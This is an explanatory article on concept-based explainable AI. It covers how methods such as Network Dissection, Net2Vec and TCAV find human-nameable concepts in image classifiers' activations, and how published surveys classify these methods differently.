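# Concept-based explainable AI: finding, verifying, discovering and training concepts in neural networks

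## What a concept-based explanation is

Concept-based explainable AI is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods describe a neural network in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name or recognise, such as "striped", "has a beak" or, for a restaurant review, "complains about the service". Most other explanation methods score individual pixels or words in the raw input. Most work in the field deals with images. In the survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), nearly all the methods for explaining existing networks deal with image classifiers, and a few extend to text, video, graphs or time series.

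### A network in two halves

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them through repeated small corrections. The network computes in stages called layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs using its own weights and passes the results on. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high enters as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. By the last layers, only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers may remain, and the network uses them to compute one score for each class, such as parrot, woodpecker or gull.

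A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one input. If the layer has d outputs, its activations for one photograph are a list of d numbers, which we can treat as a point in d-dimensional space. The layer's latent space is the space of all activations it can produce.

Most concept methods begin by choosing a layer and cutting the network there. Call the part up to and including that layer h, and the part after it g. Then

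f(x) = g(h(x)),

where x is the input, h(x) its activations at the chosen layer and f(x) the output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe methods of every kind in this notation. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models, call the first half the feature extractor and the second the predictor. The letters vary from author to author: in Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, h is the second half.

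The user chooses the layer at which to cut the network, and a different layer can give a different explanation. Even if h(x) contains the information that a bird has a hooked beak, g may not use it, so finding a concept in the activations does not show that the output depends on it.

### From heatmap to concept

The established way to explain a single output is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its influence on that output. For an image, the scores have the same shape as the picture, so one can lay them over it as a heatmap, often called a saliency map. Some methods disturb the input, for example by covering a patch of a photograph with grey and recording how far the model's score for "parrot" falls. Others compute the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes as a pixel changes. The two approaches are closely related, as Poché and colleagues note, because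 the gradient measures the effect of a vanishingly small disturbance. For text, the methods score words. One of Poché and colleagues' examples is an emotion classifier that labels a sentence "joy" mainly because of the word "thrilled".

Suppose a network that names birds labels a photograph "parrot". A heatmap of that output might highlight the head, most strongly around the beak. This shows the viewer which region mattered, but not whether it was the beak's curve, colour or size. A concept explanation of the same output names the property, in this case a hooked beak. Poeta and colleagues, who use bird recognition as their running example, write such a rule as Beak → Parrot. The rule applies to other photographs too, so anyone can test it by running pictures of hooked beaks through the network. Because the rule describes the network and not birds, it can be accurate even when the network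 is wrong. Hawks also have hooked beaks, and a network that followed the rule strictly would call them parrots.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) made both kinds of explanation for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a type of woodpecker. The heatmap marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape had mattered. Comparing it with heatmaps for other birds helped little, because those almost always marked the head or upper body too.

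Their own method, Concept Relevance Propagation, traces the output score backwards through the network, but only along paths through one chosen channel, a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Each channel gets its own heatmap and a set of other images for which that channel contributed most. After going through those images, the researchers named two channels on the bird's head "red spot" and "black eyes", two on the torso "dots" and one on the wings "elongated dots and stripes". The dotted texture was the most relevant feature for this prediction, which the single heatmap had not shown. The researchers acknowledge that the names rest on their own subjective reading of the example images.

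### Two failures of heatmaps

Poeta and colleagues distinguish between where a network is looking and what it is seeing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a heatmap that marks a twenty-year-old's teeth as evidence for the class "young adult", when the cue may be either the whiteness of the teeth or the smile. Sometimes the location is enough. The same paper mentions a classifier that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark. A heatmap reveals that problem because the highlighted lettering has only one plausible interpretation.

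Achtibat and colleagues tested people on a case of this easier sort. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had influenced the prediction. With the concept explanations, participants detected the influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it did not. With Grad-CAM, the best of the four heatmap methods in the study, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With Integrated Gradients, another common heatmap method, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, which is about chance, but the participants who saw those maps reported the highest confidence. Heatmaps should have suited this task, since a border is defined by its location. However, the method's inventors ran the study, and the participants knew in advance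 which flaw to look for and rated the concept explanations the least clear.

An earlier experiment described by Yeh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Fifty people had to work out whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed underneath. Using heatmaps, 52% answered correctly, but almost everyone did when given scores for the two concepts.

A more basic fault is that some heatmaps hardly depend on the network, which makes it unsafe to judge a heatmap by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) overwrote a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end down, until nothing it had learned remained. At each step they recomputed the heatmaps, including those for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should,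 but those from Guided Backpropagation did not. This variant of the gradient method sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner-looking pictures. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any network. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible through several rounds of randomisation, although the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original almost at once.

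How much this counts against particular methods is in dispute. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test pictures mostly show one centred object. Even an untrained network may yield a map of that object, which is also the correct map, so a lack of change proves little. They built tasks in which the correct map should differ from an untrained network's, for instance by putting an espresso and a baboon in one frame and letting only the espresso determine the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks and marked the correct half of the picture. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that heatmaps of pure noise score very well under randomisation. They also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients on a different measure, how strongly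 the prediction changes when the map's highest-ranked regions are blurred.

These objections are reasons not to use the test to rank methods. Both papers still require an explanation of a network to depend on the network, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. An explanation does not meet this requirement just because it uses concepts instead of pixels. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) warns that a concept explanation of an existing network can depend heavily on which example images the user supplies for the concept and which layer the user picks.

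### What counts as a concept

Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function c from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1. For "hooked beak", c(x) is 1 if photograph x shows one, 0 if it does not, and in between if the beak is only slightly curved. This definition does not involve a network, so connecting a concept to one requires an extractor e, a function that maps the activations h(x) of a chosen layer to a number between 0 and 1 that is close to c(x). If a good extractor exists, we can read the concept from that layer.

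The definition is very wide. A function that returns 1 for every photograph with an even number of green pixels satisfies it, though hardly anyone would call that a concept. Other authors use narrower definitions. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human has defined. Poché and colleagues define concepts as interpretable features that the model computes and uses. Under the first definition, it makes sense to ask whether a network has the concept "hooked beak" at all, whereas under the second, a property that the network does not use is not one of its concepts. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether a method "finds concepts" comes from this difference in definitions.

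Poeta and colleagues sort the concepts in use into four kinds. Their "symbolic concepts" are human-defined attributes such as "beak", "green" and "striped". People choose these words in advance and generally have to label images for them too. Clusters come from the network's activations. To find them, one runs many photographs through h, groups activations that lie close together and looks for what the members of each group share. In a bird classifier, the members of one group might all be green birds, but those of another might share something that has no name.

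Prototypes are training examples or pieces of them, such as the patch of one particular photograph that shows a hooked beak. The network's weights must encode prototypes explicitly, which distinguishes them from clusters. Whether a piece of a photograph counts as a concept is a matter of judgement, but the survey includes prototypes because they are higher-level than single pixels. Textual concepts are phrases taken from a description of a class, such as "a bird with bright feathers". A language model can write the description, and the classifier uses a numerical encoding of each phrase.

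### The questions and the two divisions

Concept verification tests whether a network encodes a concept chosen in advance, for example whether one can tell from h(x) that a photograph shows a hooked beak. The best-known tool for this is the concept activation vector, a direction in the latent space that stands for "more of the concept". Verification can also use several such detectors to check rules, such as whether the network ever outputs "parrot" when its activations indicate that there is no beak. Concept discovery starts without a list of concepts, extracts recurring patterns from the activations and then tries to name them.

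How much a concept contributes to an output is the business of concept attribution. It has to take account of g, whereas detection needs only h. The distinction is easy to lose in practice, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that concept-based methods typically establish correlations and not causes. Those who are free to train the network themselves can try to make it use chosen concepts from the start, by neural concept learning. (In description logic, a family of formal languages for knowledge bases, "concept learning" means something else: in Kamdem Teyou, Demir and Ngonga Ngomo (2026), *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning*, it is the search for a logical expression that covers a set of positive examples and excludes the negative ones.)

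Concept-based methods are either post-hoc or explainable by design. A post-hoc method explains a network that is already trained, without changing it. An explainable-by-design model contains a layer that represents concepts, and its prediction passes through that layer. In a concept bottleneck model, h(x) is the list of concept values c₁(x), …, cₖ(x), and g computes the prediction from these values alone. The part of the model that computes the concepts is still a deep network, so "by design" is a weaker claim here than elsewhere in explainable AI, where it usually refers to decision trees and other models simple enough to read in full.

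Post-hoc methods are the only option when nobody can or will retrain an existing network, and they do not reduce its accuracy. But as Poeta and colleagues stress, the network was not trained with the concepts, so there is no guarantee that it uses them. A model built around concepts removes part of that doubt, but it requires a new training run and often a lot of labelling.

Whether a method is supervised or unsupervised depends only on whether it uses labels for the concepts. Bird photographs labelled by species are still unlabelled in this sense unless someone has also recorded which ones show a hooked beak. The two divisions are independent, and all four combinations exist, although the survey found prototypes and textual concepts only in models built around them. A supervised method can find only concepts that someone thought to label, so it would miss a copyright watermark in pictures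 of horses, for example, which an unsupervised method may find. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* points out that unsupervised methods may also return patterns that the network uses but that mean nothing to a person.

Poché and colleagues sketch how such a discovery might help someone debug an emotion classifier for text. The heatmap highlights words that look sensible, but the predictions are often wrong. The concepts extracted from the activations suggest that the classifier does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well, and the user traces the errors to data sources that numbered the emotion classes differently.

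## How surveys divide the field

Most surveys of concept-based methods use the two divisions from the previous section, post-hoc or by design and supervised or unsupervised. They differ in which methods they count as part of the field and how they sort methods within those divisions, so a method may be grouped with different methods in each survey or missing from some. Anyone who uses a survey to choose a method, or to judge how much research exists on a topic, needs to know its search method and inclusion criteria.

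### What each survey counted

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, reviewed more than thirty methods. She started from four papers from 2017 to 2019, followed their references two levels deep, and searched Google Scholar for the phrases "Concept Analysis" and "Concept Embedding Analysis". She filtered the results by title and abstract. A method qualified if it linked concepts to vectors or sub-spaces in a network's latent space and the link held across different inputs.

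Poeta and colleagues followed a more formal procedure and included a wider range of methods. They searched five digital libraries for peer-reviewed papers from top-ranked AI conferences and journals, added influential papers that those works cite, and agreed on the final selection by consensus. They accepted concept-based explanations whether or not these involved a vector in the latent space. Only they include the method Causal Concept Effect (CaCE, 2019), which generates versions of a picture with and without a concept and measures how the network's output changes. CaCE falls outside Schwalbe's definition because it needs no representation of the concept inside the network, though she cites the paper for its criticism of another method.

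Poeta and colleagues classify 42 methods in their tables, 16 post-hoc and 26 by design. Only eleven of these also appear in Schwalbe's method tables, one under a different name. Many of the others came out after her review, which explains much of the difference, but each survey also omits some older methods that the other includes. Schwalbe's review omits self-explaining neural networks (2018), which learn their own concepts by reconstructing the input, and Poeta and colleagues omit regression concept vectors (2018), which represent a graded quantity instead of a yes-or-no property.

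Search terms also shaped the lists. Poeta and colleagues searched for "prototype" as an alternative to "concept-based", and seven of their 26 by-design models are prototype networks, while Schwalbe lists two. Supervised post-hoc methods make up 13 of the 29 rows in Schwalbe's tables (some rows hold two related methods), but only nine of the 42 entries in Poeta and colleagues' list. Neither list is a fair enough sample to show that one family of methods attracts more research than another.

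The surveys' stated counts don't always match their own lists. Schwalbe's abstract gives fifteen image datasets, but her table lists eighteen. Poeta and colleagues give thirteen "dimensions of analysis" but list fourteen. They also write that no earlier survey focuses on the concept-based field. That is true of systematic reviews with a published protocol, but Schwalbe's earlier review had the same focus, though it used a narrower definition.

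Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) wrote a short survey, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, to connect neural networks with symbolic reasoning. They regard concepts as the natural link, since logical rules need named properties to refer to. They cover both vision and language, whereas earlier surveys had covered only one or the other, but they give no search procedure or count of the papers reviewed. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), whose five authors include Schwalbe, is a critique of the field. It focuses on neglected problems and deliberately leaves aside well-known ones, including concept leakage, the cost of labels and how to evaluate explanations. Its list of open challenges therefore omits several of the field's most serious weaknesses.

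Other surveys cover a single purpose or family of methods. Gupta and Narayanan (2024) cover the use of concepts to improve models, and Sinha and Zhang (2025) cover risks. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) review over 100 papers on bottleneck models and distinguish what a concept means from how a model detects it.

### What a corpus ending in July 2023 leaves out

Poeta and colleagues published their article in 2025 but collected papers only up to July 2023. They discuss some later work in a section on trends, without assigning it to a category or describing it along their dimensions.

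The largest omission is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few vectors chosen from a large learned dictionary. Poeta and colleagues mention it in one sentence, as a way to separate the unrelated things that a single neuron responds to. A later cutoff date alone might not have brought it into their tables, because the paper they cite for it, by Bricken and colleagues (2023), appeared in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an online series outside the conferences and journals they searched. Under their rules, that paper could be included only as an influential work cited by papers in those venues.

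They also do not classify several methods built on CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts into the same space so that one can measure how well a phrase fits a picture. Some researchers use CLIP to obtain a concept vector from a written description, without labelled pictures. Others break CLIP's representations down into concepts. A third group of papers inserts concept layers into language models and image generators so that users can steer the output.

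This affects what readers can conclude from the tables, where every post-hoc method explains a classifier. The by-design models also classify, except that one can also do regression (predicting a number) and one can do clustering. A reader relying only on the tables would conclude that concept methods hardly exist for networks that generate text or pictures, which was closer to the truth in 2022 than in 2025.

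### What each scheme sorts by

Schwalbe sorts methods by how they are built. Her basic unit is the "concept model", a simple model that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. She records its type (linear, clustering or small neural network), how it is fitted, how it measures distance between vectors, how much of the layer it takes as input at once, and what it outputs. For "beak", the output might be a yes or no for the whole photograph, a mask covering the beak's pixels, or the position of the beak's centre.

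A helper that outputs masks usually has to learn from masks, and outlining thousands of beaks takes far longer than ticking a box for each photograph. The scheme is less useful to someone who starts from a question about the network, because it does not sort methods by what users learn from their explanations. Schwalbe treats a concept's influence on the output as something one can calculate once a vector exists, and lists the formulas in a separate chapter.

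Poeta and colleagues start from the user's situation and divide concept explanations into three types. A class-concept relation connects a concept with an output, as in "beaks count towards parrot". A node-concept association connects a concept with a unit inside the network. A concept visualisation shows which parts of the input stand for the concept. They then offer a decision tree that leads to one of the nine categories in at most three questions.

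Suppose a museum has a bird classifier that nobody can retrain and a set of photographs labelled for beaks. It therefore needs a post-hoc method, and the labels let it use a supervised one. The choice then depends on which explanation the museum wants. Methods for class-concept relations show whether beaks matter for "parrot", and methods for node-concept associations show which units respond to beaks. Without labels, the museum would be left with unsupervised post-hoc methods, which form a single category.

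The other six categories are for people who can build the model themselves. If their training data has concept labels, they can train the model on concepts and classes together. If the labels are in a separate dataset, they can add the concepts to a network after its ordinary training, which Poeta and colleagues call concept instillation. If they have only a few labels, they can mix labelled and unlabelled concepts. If they have no labels, they can let the model form clusters or prototypes, or have a language model write descriptions of the classes.

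The tree is easy to use, but none of its questions concerns how a method gets its evidence, so CaCE, which changes the input, shares a category with methods that only examine the latent space. The tables also have no column for how a method represents a concept. As a result, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) and Concept Activation Regions have identical entries for type of concept, type of explanation and scope, even though the regions were designed to avoid TCAV's assumption that a flat boundary separates examples of a concept from everything else.

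In their 2023 survey, Lee and colleagues divide methods by whether they explain single neurons or whole layers. They subdivide the neuron-level methods by type of evidence. Some methods compare a neuron's activity with the places where a concept occurs, and others intervene on the neuron. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers replaced a neuron's activation in a language model with the value it would have had if the subject of the sentence had been plural instead of singular, and measured how far the model's preference between verb forms shifted. The scheme's main strength is that it separates correlation from intervention. The survey also covers work on language models, which hardly appears in the vision surveys.

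The boundary between neurons and layers is less convincing. A vector over a layer has one weight per neuron, so a vector with only one nonzero weight represents a single neuron. Lee and colleagues file concept bottleneck models under layers, even though each concept in these models has its own neuron. They also separate concept activation vectors from "probing", the name in language research for training a classifier on a layer's activations. They say that a concept activation vector comes from a linear yes-or-no classifier for one concept, while a probe chooses among several labels, such as parts of speech. Their discussion of probing includes the usual warning about mere correlation, which applies just as much to the classifier behind a concept activation vector.

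Lee and colleagues organise their 2024 critique around which concepts to look for, how to represent them, and how to use them to change a model. They object to representing each concept as a single vector, which the other surveys mostly accept. In large networks for detecting objects, examples of one concept can spread across the latent space, overlap with examples of other concepts or fall into separate groups. A single vector cannot express any of this, so they recommend regions or probability distributions. They also point out that researchers have mostly studied static properties in convolutional networks, the older standard design for image models. Researchers have given little attention to movement in video or to vision transformers, a newer design in which a unit no longer corresponds directly to a place in the image.

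### The same four methods in each scheme

Four methods show how far the schemes differ. Net2Vec (2018) learns weights for a layer's channels so that their weighted sum marks the pixels showing a concept. TCAV (2018) learns a concept activation vector from labelled examples and counts how often a small step along it would raise a class's score. The third method is the sparse autoencoder, and the fourth is the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which computes concept scores from a trained network's activations and trains a simple new predictor on those scores.

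| Method | Schwalbe | Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Poeta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net2Vec | Post-hoc, supervised ("concept localization"); linear, outputs a mask | Neuron level, by similarity; cited again at layer level | Post-hoc, supervised; one vector per concept | Post-hoc, supervised; node-concept association |
| TCAV | Post-hoc, supervised ("concept localization"); linear, outputs yes or no | Layer level, concept activation vectors | Post-hoc, supervised; one vector per concept | Post-hoc, supervised; class-concept relation |
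| Sparse autoencoder | Absent | Absent | Only a proposal for vision transformers | Named among trends, no category |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Absent | Layer level, with bottleneck models | Concept control: edits a trained model through its concept vectors | Explainable by design, supervised; concept instillation |

Two of the schemes group Net2Vec with TCAV, and the other two separate them. Schwalbe groups them because both fit a linear model to a layer's activations and keep its weight vector. Poeta and colleagues separate them because Net2Vec's weights show how much each channel contributes to a concept, while TCAV's score relates the concept to a class. Both descriptions are correct, but separating the methods hides the fact that TCAV has two parts, a vector and a score. The score does not depend on how the vector was obtained, so a similar score could be calculated for a vector from Net2Vec.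 Schwalbe's grouping is therefore more helpful for combining methods, while the grouping by explanation type is better for using a published method as it stands.

The disagreement over post-hoc bottlenecks is about what "post-hoc" means. The original network keeps its weights, which suggests a post-hoc method, but a new predictor now makes the predictions from the concept scores alone. In its basic form, the combined model is therefore explainable by design, and its explanations describe that model rather than the original network. According to Poeta and colleagues, its accuracy is comparable to the original network's but slightly lower, so the two models must give different predictions for some inputs.

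The decision tree can mislead in this case. Its first question is whether the user can modify the model. The museum cannot retrain its network, so it would answer no and never reach the category that contains post-hoc bottlenecks, even though these require only access to the network's activations and permission to fit a small predictor. Poeta and colleagues add to the confusion by writing that explainable-by-design methods require training from scratch, because concept instillation, as they define it, begins with a trained network. The surveys also disagree about a similar method, Concept-based Model Extraction (2020), which predicts concepts from a trained network's layers and fits a decision tree or a linear model to them. Schwalbe lists it as post-hoc, while Poeta and colleagues list it as explainable by design.

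Sparse autoencoders would fit fairly easily into some of these schemes. Schwalbe groups together unsupervised post-hoc methods that approximate a layer's activations as a product of two tables of numbers, one holding the concept vectors and the other recording how strongly each concept is present. A sparse autoencoder similarly approximates activations from a dictionary, but with only a few entries active at once. It would also join the unsupervised post-hoc methods in the scheme of Poeta and colleagues, but their definition of an unsupervised concept as a cluster of similar samples describes it less well. One photograph activates several dictionary entries, whereas ordinary clustering assigns each item to one group.

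### The place of post-hoc supervised embeddings

A post-hoc supervised concept embedding is a simple model that uses the activations of an unmodified network to predict a concept chosen by the user. Network Dissection, which Schwalbe treats as the family's starting point, matched concepts with single channels in 2017. A year later, Net2Vec and TCAV replaced the single channel with a weighted combination. Lee and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these linear models were still the basis of essentially all post-hoc supervised techniques, including those that represent concepts by regions or graded values.

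These methods need labels for the concepts, and the amount and kind vary widely. Of the datasets Schwalbe lists, CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Broden, made for Network Dissection, covers 1,197 concepts in 63,305 images, but some concepts have as few as ten examples. Existing annotations can sometimes replace new labelling. In an earlier study, Schwalbe used the body joints marked in photographs of people to make masks for arms, legs and other parts. CLIP-based methods that start from a written description avoid labelling pictures, although the result depends on how well CLIP matches images to the description.

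With labelled examples, the user can test for any concept, including ones that are not among the network's outputs. For example, a pedestrian detector outputs only the positions of people, but its owner can check whether it represents heads and legs. Testing another concept later requires new examples and a new vector, but the network doesn't have to be retrained. A bottleneck model trained on concepts usually needs more training to add a concept.

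Methods that leave the network unchanged can recover concepts less accurately than training a model to predict them. Poeta and colleagues report a comparison on the CUB dataset in which linear models predicted concepts from an ordinary network's activations with 91% accuracy, against 97% for a model trained to predict the concepts. They take this as a sign that the ordinary network had learned many of the concepts but was not guaranteed to learn them all.

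The embeddings are also useful to other families, such as verification, where they supply the truth values that logical rules need. Schwalbe describes a test of the rule that dogs are mammals. The researchers translated the rule into fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, and used the network's output scores to calculate how well the rule held on a set of test pictures. Concept embeddings allow the same kind of test for properties that the network does not output, such as "a head belongs to a person".

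Some unsupervised methods of concept attribution use the TCAV score, which was designed for concepts that a user names. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), from 2019, cuts images into segments, clusters the segments by their activations and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. A method for video networks does the same with segments of video.

Post-hoc bottlenecks can take their concept layer directly from this family. In one version, the builder learns concept activation vectors from a labelled dataset, measures each picture's activations against them and passes the results to the new predictor. Neural Stethoscopes (2018), small networks attached to a layer of a larger one and trained to predict a concept, blur the boundary further. A stethoscope is a post-hoc embedding if its training leaves the larger network unchanged, but the training can also update the larger network and force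 it to represent the concept.

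## Finding a user-defined concept inside a trained network

Fitting a concept embedding requires a layer to search and a probe dataset of labelled examples of the concept. The main methods differ in how tightly they constrain the embedding. The most restrictive method selects a single channel, while the most permissive fits a new vector to every image.

Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so its output is a stack of coarse grids called activation maps, one for each channel. The numbers at one position across all channels form an activation pixel, which roughly describes the corresponding patch of the image.

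### Matching single channels to labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested every channel of a layer as a detector for every concept in their Broden dataset. The method needs a trained network and images in which people have marked where each concept appears, but it involves no training. For each channel, the researchers collected the activations at all positions in all images and found the level that only the top 0.5% exceed. They then enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the photograph and marked every pixel above that level. This gave them a mask, which they compared with the human-made mask for each concept by intersection over union (IoU):

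IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one of the masks).

Both counts are totals over all the relevant images. A score of 1 means the masks coincide, and 0 means they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with the highest-scoring concept. The output is a list of channels, each with a score and at most one label.

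The 0.5% cut-off helps keep IoU scores low, so a threshold of 0.04 is less lenient than it seems. If a concept fills 5% of an image, a mask that covers 0.5% of the image and lies wholly inside the concept has an IoU of only 0.1. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

To check the labels, the researchers showed people the image patches that activated a channel most strongly and asked whether the label described most of them. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. These percentages cover only channels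 for which people had already agreed on a description, 194 of the 256 in the last layer.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are more meaningful than random directions in the latent space. They rotated the space at random, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it and make exactly the same predictions, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned some concepts with individual channels.

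However, according to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any channel. The paper also notes that a match does not show whether the network uses the channel.

### One weight per channel

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued that at least some concepts must be spread over several channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need for a complex scene. For each concept, they learned one weight per channel, using the same kind of labelled images as Network Dissection. At each position, they replaced a channel's activation with 1 if it exceeded the channel's 0.5% cut-off and with 0 otherwise, multiplied these values by the weights and added them up. A sigmoid function mapped the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and positions above 0.5 counted as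 showing the concept.

The model applies the same weights at every position, so it is a 1×1 convolution, a filter that takes in one activation pixel at a time. Network Dissection corresponds to the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Training looks for the weights that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [α·M·Y + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − Y)],

where the sum runs over the pixels of N images. M is the model's output at a pixel, and Y is 1 if the pixel shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The first term rewards high outputs inside the labelled area, and the second rewards low outputs outside it. Since most concepts cover a small part of the picture, a model could otherwise do well by marking nothing. The factor α is 1 minus the average share of the picture that the concept covers, so it gives the rarer concept pixels more weight. Training produces a weight vector for the concept, and this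 vector can then mark the concept in new images.

Suppose a layer has three channels and the concept vector for "hooked beak" is (1, −1, 0.5). Activity in the first and third channels raises a position's score, and activity in the second lowers it. A position is classified as a beak if its score is above 0.5.

| Activation pixel | Score | Marked as beak | Really a beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | yes | yes |
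| (0, 1, 1) | 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | no | no |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.0 | yes | no |
| (0, 0, 0.4) | 0 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | no | no |

The two masks share one position and together cover two, so the IoU is 0.5. The model is right about three of the four positions, an accuracy of 75%. If the picture had another hundred background positions and the model left them all unmarked, its accuracy would rise to 99%, but the IoU would still be 0.5. IoU is therefore more informative than accuracy for small objects.

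The example uses the activations without first turning them into zeros and ones. Schwalbe (2021) simplified Net2Vec in this way in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, after finding that that initial cut-off made no difference to test results. Her model also learns a bias, a constant added to the score before the sigmoid. A bias of −0.5 would have the same effect as the threshold of 0.5 in the example.

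In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Fong and Vedaldi's weighted combinations of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts at marking the concept's pixels, and for 88.1% at detecting whether an image contained the concept. For marking pixels, performance peaked with 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Many of the failures had too little data. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at detection, 103 had at most 20 positive examples.

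Weight vectors can also be used to compare concepts, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) when the vectors were trained to mark pixels, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) when they were trained on the yes-or-no task, probably because a label for the whole image does not separate a dog from whatever usually appears with it. A concept's vector therefore depends on the task used to train it, even in the same layer of the same network.

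A concept's score also depends on how its embedding is trained. Net2Vec's average IoU for object parts was below 0.05, and Schwalbe points out that a model could match that score by marking the whole image. She replaced the loss with one that directly rewards overlap, changed the optimiser and used smaller batches. The scores for arms, legs and other body parts then rose considerably in the same networks. A poor score may therefore reflect a badly fitted embedding rather than a missing concept.

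### Concept activation vectors

Some concepts, such as "rainy", have no outline to mark. The method of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, needs only two sets of pictures. One set shows the concept, for example striped objects, and the other usually consists of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the activations of the two groups,

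w·h(x) + b = 0,

by adjusting the vector w and the number b until the left-hand side is positive for as many striped pictures as possible and negative for as many others as possible. The vector w is the boundary's normal, meaning that it stands at right angles to the boundary, and it points to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector. A step along it raises the classifier's score for "striped" faster than an equally long step in any other direction. The TCAV score uses it to measure how sensitive a class is to the concept.

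Unlike Net2Vec, this method uses the whole layer at once. For a layer with 512 channels on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, the vector has 100,352 weights instead of 512. It indicates whether a picture shows the concept, but not where. Schwalbe's review mentions that some later methods average each channel over all positions to save memory.

The picture sets can be small. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each concept from an image search engine to test whether a network associated dumbbells with arms. The vector represents only the difference between the two sets, so the second set matters as much as the first. Contrasting stripes with dots and meshes instead of random pictures gives a vector that distinguishes stripes from other textures.

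In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can split a few dozen pictures into almost any two sets. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even a random selection of images produces a vector. The classifier's accuracy is therefore informative only when measured on pictures it was not fitted to. Kim and colleagues also checked vectors by sorting new pictures by their similarity to them. Among pictures of stripes, those most similar to a vector for "CEO" showed pinstripes, and among pictures of neckties, those most similar to a vector for "model women" showed women wearing them. Sorting can confirm that a vector represents the intended concept and reveal biases in the example pictures.

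### Why the embedding is linear

A more powerful classifier would usually find the concept more accurately, but we would learn less about the network from its success. The network computes the activations h(x) from the picture x, so they cannot contain any information about the beak that was not already in the pixels. A large neural network trained on raw pixels and beak labels would learn to recognise hooked beaks. If we attached such a network to a layer and it succeeded, we would not know whether the original network had contributed anything. A weighted sum can hardly recognise a beak from raw pixels, so if it succeeds on the activations, the earlier layers must have done most of the computation needed to recognise the beak.

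Another reason to use a linear model is that each unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the activations. A single later unit could therefore detect a concept that a linear model can detect, though this does not show that any unit does. A linear embedding is also practical because it gives one vector per concept, and vectors are easy to compare, add and use in derivatives.

The argument fails for some very simple concepts. A weighted sum of raw pixels can detect a picture's dominant colour, so finding "red" in a layer with a linear model is little evidence of what the network learned. Comparing the result with that of the same model fitted to the pixels, or to an untrained network, would be more informative. The argument also doesn't imply that networks store concepts linearly. Fong and Vedaldi list linearity among the limitations of their method.

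### Regions instead of directions

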